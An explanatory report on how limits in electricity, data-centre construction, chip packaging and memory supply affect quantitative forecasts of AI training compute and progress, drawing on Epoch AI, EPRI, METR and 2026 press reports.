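# Physical, experimental and economic limits in forecasts of AI progress

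## How limits on inputs affect a forecast

Forecasts of AI progress estimate how capable AI systems will be at some future date, or when they will first manage some task. Most quantitative forecasts start from inputs. Developers have built better systems by using more computing power, data and research, and computing power in particular has grown at a fairly steady rate for years. A forecaster can extend that growth and estimate the capability that would result. This method works only while the inputs keep growing. Limits on electricity, chip production or investment can hold one input back, and the forecast then depends on how that shortfall affects overall progress.

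### The inputs

Forecasters track computing power, or compute, more closely than anything else. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications, and they measure the capacity of a chip or data centre in operations per second (FLOP/s). AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute is used for the run that produces a released model, in which chips process the training data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Experimental compute is used to test ideas in runs that do not produce a released model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for customers or for the company's own research.

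Confusing training compute with total development compute can make an increase look like a decrease. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

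Compute requires processors, memory, electricity, and buildings to house the hardware. Data is a separate input, mostly text and images, but increasingly also records of tasks that a model attempts during training. Researchers supply ideas and the code to test them, and AI systems now do part of that work. Money pays for all of these inputs, but extra spending takes time to have an effect. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so a company that is short of sites can't fix the shortage quickly by spending more.

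Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that compute is the input that sets the pace of AI progress. It argues that public text and other kinds of data should last for at least a few more years of growth, and that developers can use compute to generate more training data. The most valuable new algorithms have been the ones that let developers use more compute, and there is some evidence that finding them takes compute too. Epoch calls this last point a key uncertainty. If better algorithms do not depend on more compute, capabilities could improve faster than Epoch forecasts.

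### Effective compute and growth rates

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this: when it doubles, half the compute suffices. Forecasters combine hardware and software in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A training run of 10^26 FLOP with methods twice as efficient as last year's is equivalent to one of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. This equivalence is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether compute and efficiency grow independently.

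Because effective compute is a product, yearly growth factors multiply. Suppose that physical compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3× (a round number for illustration; estimates differ a good deal). Effective compute then grows 15× a year. To turn a yearly growth factor g into a doubling time, divide twelve months by the number of doublings in a year:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

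A yearly growth factor of 5 from hardware gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, a factor of 3 from software gives 7.6 months, and the combined factor of 15 gives 3.1 months. Doublings per year can be added (2.3 from hardware and 1.6 from software make 3.9), but doubling times can't simply be added or averaged.

The hardware figure in this example is real. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4× a year, mostly from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2× a year, close to the measured trend, although the periods do not quite match. Higher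 spending therefore also accounts for most of the recent growth, about three quarters on a logarithmic scale.

Small errors in a growth factor compound. In July 2026 Epoch AI gave a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for the recent trend. Over five years, that is the difference between about a thousandfold increase and nearly an eight-thousandfold one. So even if no limit slows growth, extrapolation gives a wide range for the end of the decade.

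### Ceilings, slower growth and delays

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the others brings little gain. It can affect a forecast in different ways. A ceiling stops growth at some level. A lasting shortage may let growth continue at a lower rate. A one-off delay, such as a data centre that opens six months late, pushes everything back by a fixed amount of time, and growth then resumes at the old pace. The table shows the training compute of the largest run, from a starting value of 1.

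| Years from start | Trend, 5× a year | Ceiling at 100 | Growth of 3.6× a year | Six-month delay in year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 47 | 56 |
| 4 | 625 | 100 | 168 | 280 |

The ceiling has no visible effect until the run reaches it, shortly before the end of the third year. Slower growth causes a delay that increases over time: the level that the trend reaches in four years takes five, and the level that it reaches in eight takes ten. With a fixed delay, every later milestone arrives six months late. The delayed path lies below the slowed one for more than the first two years, so one disappointing year is poor evidence about which of the two is under way, even though their long-run outcomes are very different.

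Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. Without the 1.4× from longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6×, unless developers made up the difference with more chips, which Epoch notes they could.

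In 2024, Epoch AI made the fullest attempt to estimate a ceiling on AI training runs, asking how large one could be by 2030. It estimated the largest run that power, chip production, data and communication delays within the run would each allow. The lowest of these estimates sets the ceiling. Power from data centres spread across the United States would allow between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP, while communication delays would allow at least 3 × 10^30, so faster networks would not make a larger run possible without more power. Epoch's overall estimate was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, with power likely to be the first limit reached.

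A hundredfold range for the limit set by power is nearly useless as an estimate of FLOP. The range of dates for reaching that limit is much narrower, because compute growing at 5× a year increases a hundredfold in less than three years. For the same reason, a tenfold higher ceiling allows only about seventeen more months of growth at that rate.

The limit on an input can itself grow. *AI in 2030* put a single frontier run at about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, so that share could grow at most fortyfold. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 2.3× a year and the largest runs 4× to 5×. At those rates, a run would need all of the world's capacity in roughly five to seven years, or later if some of the growth comes from longer runs, which need no extra chips. The practical limit comes sooner, because no developer could really take the whole world's supply. After that, runs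 can grow only as fast as capacity does, so the limit slows their growth rather than stopping it. Epoch AI expects something similar for whole companies. The leading laboratories have expanded their compute faster than the world's total, partly because they started with a modest share. When that share becomes much larger, their growth will depend on how many chips the industry makes.

If physical compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving 3× a year, effective compute would still double every 7.6 months. Whether efficiency could keep improving that fast without more hardware depends on how well one input can substitute for another.

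### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can add. A haulier with ten lorries and ten drivers, for example, gains almost nothing from an eleventh driver. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, as gas can replace coal in a country's electricity supply. Most pairs lie somewhere in between, and their position can depend on the timescale. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch thought that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could obtain far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. Money can make up for a shortage of power over that period, but hardly at all over six months.

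Data and compute are partial substitutes. A laboratory that lacks enough human-written text can use compute to generate training problems and have a model attempt them. Chips and training time can also replace each other within limits, since a run on twice as many chips takes about half as long. Shortages of these inputs tend to slow growth or raise its cost, and rarely stop it.

Researchers and experimental compute seem closer to complements than substitutes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers come up with ideas and write the tests, compute runs the tests, and neither is of much use without the other. In practice, though, the two need not grow in fixed proportion, since a laboratory with idle chips gains from more researchers, and a good researcher can drop a bad idea without testing it. How far research staff can usefully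 outgrow compute matters a great deal once AI systems act as researchers, because a laboratory can then multiply its research staff far faster than anyone can build data centres. Progress speeds up on existing chips if ideas and careful analysis can replace most experiments, but otherwise the extra researchers have to wait for compute.

### The missing compute figures for 2026

Working out how much of recent AI progress came from more hardware and how much from better methods requires figures for training compute, which the public record lacks for the newest systems. As of November 2026, there appears to be no published estimate, beyond openly labelled guesses, for any of the year's closed frontier models (those whose developers keep the model and the details of its training private). In July, the largest training run that Epoch listed as known was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about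 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers do disclose some details of their training runs. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that GPT-6 Astra, the company's September flagship model, was its first run on more than 100,000 processors. Calculating the total FLOP also requires the speed of each processor at the numerical precision used, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the length of the run. If outsiders' highest plausible value for each of these three is twice the lowest, their highest estimate of the total is eight times the lowest, a gap of more than a year of growth on trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a speculative figure of about 10^27 FLOP for that model, based on Anthropic's overall chip supply, and adds that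 no reliable estimates for recent models could be found. The problem predates this year's models. When it listed models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found several whose developers had given too little information for a direct estimate.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a forecaster who does not know physical compute cannot work out efficiency from effective compute alone. Suppose benchmark scores imply that effective compute rose 30-fold in a year. The developer could have used ten times the hardware with methods three times as efficient, or three times the hardware with methods ten times as efficient. If a chip shortage limits hardware growth to 2× the following year and efficiency improves at the same rate as before, effective compute grows 6× in the first case and 20× in the second. Estimating hardware growth from the scores does not help,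 because the estimate has to assume the efficiency gain that the forecaster wants to measure.

Mythos scored above the earlier trend, which might mean that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that an unusually large increase in training compute could also have produced the jump, and that Anthropic might be unable to sustain such increases. If so, the jump would be a single step up rather than the start of faster progress.

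METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, examined Anthropic's internal data, including its training compute. Zvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own capabilities index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the speed-up today to AI's own contribution to research. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI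 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The finding that rules out training compute leaves open whether more experimental compute contributed to the speed-up. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more experimental compute, and that this compute deserves part of the credit. When the model includes this expansion, AI's share of the speed-up drops from the 80% he takes from METR's report to below half. His objection is the right one to raise, though it relies on inferring what Anthropic would sensibly have done, and there is little public evidence of what it did.

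The split also matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concludes from the public version that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. That conclusion is much less certain if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute.

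## Electricity and data-centre construction

In 2024, Epoch AI compared limits on the growth of training runs and expected electricity to be the first to stop it. Electricity use is also easier for outsiders to observe than compute. Developers rarely disclose how many FLOP a run used, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts has to deal with a utility, regulators and neighbours, so its size usually becomes public. Forecasters can therefore calculate the power that a run of a given size would need and compare it with what utilities and builders could supply.

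### The power that a training run needs

A watt is one joule per second. A run that takes N operations and lasts T seconds has to complete N ÷ T operations every second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they complete only a fraction of the operations that their rated speed would allow. Dividing by this fraction, the utilisation, gives the rated speed that the developer has to install. Dividing again by the number of operations that the hardware performs per joule turns that speed into watts. The building needs more power for cooling and for converting the supply, which an overhead factor adds at the end:

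power = operations ÷ (duration × utilisation × operations per joule) × overhead

The table applies this to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and to xAI's Grok 3, an early-2025 model whose hardware is unusually well documented. Most of the Grok 3 values come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit energy research body.

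| | Grok 3 | Run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Duration | 120 days | 216 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Operations per joule | 7.8 × 10^11 | 6.3 × 10^12 |
| Overhead of the building | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Power | 148 MW | 5.1 GW |

xAI trained Grok 3 on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. The resulting estimate of 148 MW is close to the 150 MW peak capacity that EPRI gives for xAI's Memphis site when it held 100,000 H100s. But estimates of a run's compute often start from the number of chips and the length of the run, so the match is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the compute figure of 4 × 10^26 operations. EPRI puts utilisation at 30–40% for most large runs, and at 30% the same run would have needed almost 200 MW.

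The 2030 column uses Epoch AI's assumptions from 2024. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained for 72 days. It expected chips to perform four times as many operations per joule by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training runs to last three times as long, or 216 days. Epoch AI's own estimate of about 6 GW is higher than the table's, mainly because it allowed 1,700 W for each H100 and its share of the building, compared with 1,530 W here. In the table, the 2030 run performs 500 times as many operations as Grok 3's and needs about 35 times as much power. If competition forced the developer to finish in 100 days instead of 216, the run would need 11 GW.

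The formula is of little use for this year's models because the number of training operations is unknown, but the number of chips gives a rough minimum for power draw. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 processors. If they were B200s, the generation after the H100, the run drew more than 200 MW, based on EPRI's figure of close to 2 kW per B200.

### Estimates for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the power supply of a single data-centre campus to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, based on utilities' growth plans and projects that companies were already discussing. It doubted that one campus or local network would exceed 10 GW by then, because Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had about 5 GW of peak capacity across nearly 300 sites and seemed likely to reach 10 GW by 2030.

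A training run spread across several sites could draw on more of the country's supply. American data centres of all kinds had roughly 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would take them to about 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW of that. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and give 80% of its share to one run, which would then have 8 GW. Because the starting capacity and growth rates were uncertain, the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW.

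EPRI's forecast, a year later, started from demand. The formula for power also works for growth rates, so growth in power equals growth in compute divided by growth in run length and in efficiency. If compute grows 4× a year, run length 1.26× and efficiency 1.4×, power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27× a year. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumed that compute would grow 3.6–4.9× a year and efficiency 1.33–1.52×. It assumed that run length would grow only 1.1–1.2× a year, since runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate. Random draws from these ranges produced power growth of 2.2–2.9× a year, with a median of 2.6×. Applied to a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, these rates imply 4–16 GW for the largest run in 2030, with about 9.5 GW at the median rate.

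EPRI itself considers the upper end less likely. If training runs stop getting longer, a developer may accept slower growth in compute rather than build a larger site to compensate.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 AI clusters, each on one campus. They found that the power needs of the ten leading clusters had doubled every year since 2019. If that continues, the leading cluster will need 9 GW in June 2030, more than any existing industrial facility uses. A single training run might not use the whole cluster, since the largest company-owned clusters have had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required.

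Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates growth of 2.1× a year in the power of individual runs and also reaches about 10 GW. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it seems, because they share much of their evidence. Epoch AI also prepared the EPRI forecast, and three of the four researchers who compiled the cluster data were affiliated with Epoch AI. The estimates also all extrapolate demand. EPRI did not model the supply of power in detail, and thought it unclear whether runs of 10 GW would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

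### The largest sites and the world total

In March 2025 the leading cluster that Pilz and colleagues could find was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had doubled to 200,000 chips and about 300 MW. Developers were planning much larger sites. EPRI's list from August 2025 includes OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, and Meta's campus in Louisiana, due to reach 1.5 GW by the end of 2027. Amazon and Anthropic planned to open an Indiana campus at 450 MW and expand it to 2.2 GW, with no date for the full size. A 1.2 GW site at the end of 2026 would have to grow about 1.8× a year to reach 9 GW by June 2030. That is a little slower than the past trend, so the plans were consistent with the forecast if the sites opened on time. Anthropic expected even faster growth, with training runs that would need 5 GW across linked sites by 2027, but gave no concrete plan for building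 those sites.

These forecasts can also be checked against the world's total AI electricity demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures EPRI cites, attributed about 15% of the world's data-centre electricity to AI. Data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, so AI drew about 7 GW on average. The IEA estimated that demand from AI-focused data centres could quadruple by 2030, to roughly 28 GW. EPRI's projections are much higher. Three of the four reach at least 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, which is an average of at least 70 GW if sites draw 70% of their rated power. Even the lowest, in which capital spending grows only 5% a year, reaches 60 GW of capacity.

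At the same 70% load, a 9 GW cluster would draw about 6 GW. That is less than a tenth of AI demand in EPRI's higher projections but more than a fifth in the IEA's. If the IEA is right, few companies could build at that scale.

Estimates of the power available for AI in the United States by 2030 have risen quickly. Epoch AI's central case in 2024 was 30 GW. A year later, EPRI estimated that the figure could exceed 50 GW. If a company could devote about 26% of 50 GW to a single training run, the same share as in Epoch AI's calculation, the run would have 13 GW rather than 8 GW.

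The top of EPRI's range for a single training run, 16 GW, is just over 1% of American generating capacity, which is around 1,300 GW. The country can generate that much power, but the hard part is delivering it to a few places within a few years.

### How long a site takes to build

A developer needs land, permits, a building, a power supply and the equipment to connect them. The times below are Epoch AI's 2024 figures, except the two years given for the data centre itself.

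| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Delivery of a transformer | up to 2 years |
| Construction of a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Construction of a gigawatt data centre | 2 years |
| Construction of a power station above 3 GW | 5 years |
| Wait to connect a new power plant to the grid | 5 years |
| Construction of a transmission line | 10 years |

Builders can work on several parts of a data-centre project at once, so the slowest part determines when the site opens. A data centre next to a strong grid connection may be ready in two years, but one that depends on a new transmission line could stand finished and empty for most of a decade. Developers therefore look first for places with spare grid capacity, which are running out. In 2024, the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for a 1 GW data centre existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find.

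Buying power from an existing plant avoids some of the wait, but it can start a dispute over who pays for the grid. Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus. Two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

Problems with turbines, permits and labour delayed projects in 2026, and they are harder to quantify. The wait for a gas turbine depends on the manufacturer's order book. A permit can take a few months, or never be granted if residents object. Crews can be scarce in one region and available in another.

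### The delays of 2026

The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a press round-up from October, quotes Brian Martucci of the trade publication Utility Dive, who found that construction remained strong overall. But several billion-dollar projects were short of workers, gas turbines or grid capacity, or waiting for permits, and many faced local opposition.

The clearest case is Project Jupiter, a large AI data centre in New Mexico that a developer is building for Oracle. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over energy delays (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, 2026). Such a notice claims relief from a contract because of events outside a company's control. State regulators had blocked a gas pipeline that would have served the site. According to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI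 Data Center Project*, Oracle wants protection from rent payments if the delays affect the planned 2028 opening. Oracle also said it was not leaving the project, so the notice is evidence of a likely delay rather than a cancellation.

Local opposition has stopped work elsewhere. Google halted construction of two data centres in Finland after protests led to an environmental review, and permitting delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. The effect varies even within one state. Builders are working on a $16 billion site for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline, also in Michigan. EPRI's August 2025 list had already marked two OpenAI sites as possibly cancelled, including a 5 GW campus that OpenAI had planned with Microsoft.

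The broadest figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by The Week, that only half of planned data-centre capacity may arrive in the near term. The effect on a forecast depends on whether the other half is cancelled or delayed. Suppose the plans would expand AI capacity 1.6× a year, the growth rate Epoch AI expected for AI's energy demand. If half of each year's additions never open, capacity grows 1.3× a year and doubles every 32 months rather than every 18. If that half opens a year late instead, growth soon returns to 1.6× a year and capacity stays about five months behind the plan.

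The plans may also include more capacity than the trend requires, in which case building half of it could be nearly enough. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, whom The Week also quotes, writes that first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline, and he doubts that all of them can deliver. Some of their projects were probably never realistic, so losing them would not slow AI down relative to a sensible forecast.

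Bryant also warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centres can hold. If so, power and buildings would limit compute before chip production does. It is hard to tell how close the industry is to that point. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal finds it curious that chipmakers have not warned about this, and suggests they may not know how much capacity is under construction and how much is idle.

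### Whether buyers can pay for a way round

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, an H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kW, so enough H100s to use a gigawatt cost around $17.6 billion. Running them at full load for a year would cost about $0.8 billion at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and only $1.5 billion at 17 cents. A company that has spent that much on chips would rather pay the higher price than leave them idle.

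Epoch AI also estimated what it would cost AI developers to pay for all the power stations themselves. Building and running gas plants that capture their carbon, which nobody has yet deployed at scale, would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030 because it assumed that computing performance per dollar would improve faster than performance per watt, so each dollar of chips would need more power. EPRI finds instead that the two improve at similar rates, which would keep the added cost near 20%. In either case, the cost of power would be unlikely to stop a developer that could afford the chips.

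AI companies have already been able to buy some power quickly. xAI used gas generators in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection, and Meta's Louisiana site will have three new gas plants. The United States has also expanded gas power on a large scale before, adding 250 GW between 2000 and 2010.

A gas plant needs turbines, which were scarce in 2026, and a supply of gas. Project Jupiter shows that gas supply can also be an obstacle, because a pipeline needs a state regulator's approval and offering more for electricity does not secure it. In 2024 the head of NextEra saw pipelines as an obstacle and thought renewable energy was more practical for AI data centres.

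Solar plants take less than two years to build and need no pipeline. They need batteries because AI chips are too expensive to leave idle at night. *AI in 2030* names solar with batteries as one of the quicker ways to add power. So far, the case for this combination rests mostly on construction times, and there is little evidence of it supplying gigawatt-scale AI sites.

Flexible demand would make better use of the existing grid. A utility has to be able to meet demand in the busiest hours of the year, so it has power to spare in most of the others. A data centre that agrees to cut its use during the busiest hours can therefore connect without a new power station. EPRI cites a Department of Energy report that found inference better suited to this than training, because an operator can send users' requests to a data centre in another region. A training run could pause too. If it stopped for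 2% of the time, a 200-day run would take about four days longer, plus the time needed to restart. That delay seems small if it lets a site open years earlier. Flexible demand would not help with a local shortage that lasts all day, or with residents who don't want the data centre at all.

These alternatives make a fixed national limit unlikely. Buyers will pay for them, but each takes time and has its own bottleneck, so spending will not add power as quickly as some expect.

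### A ceiling, or months or years of delay

Power supply is close to a hard limit on the size of a single campus in 2030. Recent power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build, and in 2024 Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any already in planning could supply an on-site data centre of more than 3 GW by 2030. A larger campus would have to draw on the grid, and a new transmission line started now would not be finished in time. A 9 GW cluster in June 2030 therefore looks unlikely, but several sites of 1 to 3 GW look achievable. Developers who want a larger training run will have to link sites, which Epoch AI considered technically feasible.

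How long a power shortage would delay the largest training run depends on whether supply keeps growing. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need 5.1 GW. If the best-supplied developer had only 2 GW, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for linked sites, it could train with about 8 × 10^28 FLOP using the same chips and run length. If power then grew fast enough for compute to continue increasing at EPRI's 4.2× a year, the larger run would come about eight months late. If supply stayed at 2 GW, only better chips could close the gap, which would take roughly three to four years if their efficiency kept improving at its past rate of 26–40% a year.

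The events of 2026 fit the shorter delay better, since construction continues and Oracle still intends to use its site. But opposition from residents and regulators, unlike a turbine shortage, could persist, and if it stops a large share of projects every year, growth in power will slow. The most reasonable assumption for a forecast is a delay of months to a couple of years, though slower growth in power after the first multi-gigawatt sites is a serious possibility.

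## Chip and memory production

AI data centers need chips as well as power. A single manufacturer in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those chips need. These suppliers have expanded quickly, but shortages, first of packaging and then of memory, have limited AI chip production since late 2024.

### From wafer to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them on silicon wafers, discs about 300 mm across. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the smallest features, which project a pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, so every advanced factory depends on its deliveries.

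TSMC then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Only a few dozen of the largest AI dies fit on one wafer, and defects ruin some of them. The percentage that work is called the yield. Factories use extremely pure silicon to keep the yield high, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

These logic dies do the arithmetic, but they sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, supplies the data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. TSMC joins logic and memory in a packaging process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which places them side by side on a thin layer of densely wired silicon. Server makers then mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors, more memory, networking equipment and cooling.

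The table is based on the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's dataset on chip components. Leading AI chips use two generations of TSMC's manufacturing process, known as 3 nm and 5 nm.

| Component | Makers | Supply in late 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 and 5 nm | TSMC (about 90%) | 1.1 million wafers a quarter | 1.5× from 2024 to 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | 1.9× in 2025, about 1.4× expected in 2026 |
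| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $11 billion a quarter | 1.9× from 2024 to 2025, in dollars |

Most of these figures are estimates based on revenue and analysts' reports, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and memory makers rarely report HBM sales separately. The dataset also leaves out servers and networking equipment, where a shortage could delay finished chips.

Making a single chip takes months. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the finished chip, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. Adding capacity takes much longer. Most new memory plants ordered during the current shortage will open in 2027 or 2028, and an advanced logic factory also takes years to build. TSMC has expanded packaging faster, roughly doubling its capacity within a year, though this required complex equipment from many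 vendors and specially trained staff.

### Calculating supply from wafers

To compare different chips, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. The computing capacity that a batch of wafers yields is then:

capacity = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × performance per chip

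The example below uses Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the computing capacity the company was selling by the end of 2025. Each B300 contains two logic dies.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 26,000 | 26,000 wafers |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 1.56 million dies |
| Yield | 70% | 1.09 million working dies |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 546,000 chips |
| Performance per chip | 2.5 H100-equivalents | 1.4 million H100-equivalents |

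The yield and the number of dies per wafer are assumed round numbers. The number of wafers is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also uses sales to calculate which components the chips must have used, because designers don't disclose their wafer orders or yields. At a yield of 50%, the same sales would have needed about 36,000 wafers.

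These 26,000 wafers were about 4% of the world's 5 nm output at the time. If all of that output had gone into B300s, one quarter's production would have been about 32 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice what the industry had ever sold, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at just over 15 million around the end of 2025. Logic wafers therefore did not limit production. A complete estimate has to calculate how many chips the supply of each component would allow and take the lowest number.

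According to Epoch AI, the four big American chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) later revised the packaging share to 80–85%. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded packaging capacity, memory became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Logic wafers could become scarce after that, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process, which has less capacity.

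### How fast world capacity is growing

In 2024, Epoch AI expected production of AI dies to grow 30–100% a year. It estimated that by 2030 one developer could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million, mainly because it was unclear how fast packaging and memory production would expand.

Part of that forecast already looks too cautious. Epoch AI expected output of leading-edge wafers to grow 5–20% a year, but its newer estimates imply that output grew about 50% from 2024 to 2025. TSMC had planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026 and expanded it by almost 90% in 2025, though growth looks slower in 2026.

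In January 2026, Epoch AI found that world AI computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×), doubling every seven months. It fitted this trend to the capacity sold each quarter. In an October update, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. The January figure is higher because it includes the 2023 surge, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers and ChatGPT had raised demand.

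The slower rate, 2.5× a year, is the better starting point for a forecast. Over four years it gives 39 times as much capacity, while 3.3× a year gives 119 times. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

Shipments of AI computing capacity were still growing in the most recent data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the capacity of 2 million H100s, double the capacity shipped in the previous quarter.

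Better chips account for about half of the growth. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6× a year since 2015, so growth of 2.5× a year needs the number of chips to grow about 1.6× a year too. If shortages held the number of chips constant, the capacity sold each year could still grow as long as designs kept improving.

Sales also differ from working capacity. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including unfinished chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 Nvidia H200s were in stock at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for export to China. Counting only operations can understate progress, because a chip's memory and connections also affect how well it runs models. Epoch AI reported in November that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year by an index that takes these into account, while 8-bit computing capacity grew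 2.6×.

### The memory shortage

Newer chips carry much more memory. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM and a B300 has 288 GB, so making the same number of chips takes about twice as much HBM. From 2024 to 2025, the four American designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

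All three HBM makers have effectively sold their entire output. In December 2025, Micron's executive vice president called the gap between demand and supply the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which analysts estimate that supply will meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company SK Group, expects the shortage to last through 2030. He knows SK Hynix's order book, but the company also benefits when customers believe they must sign long contracts.

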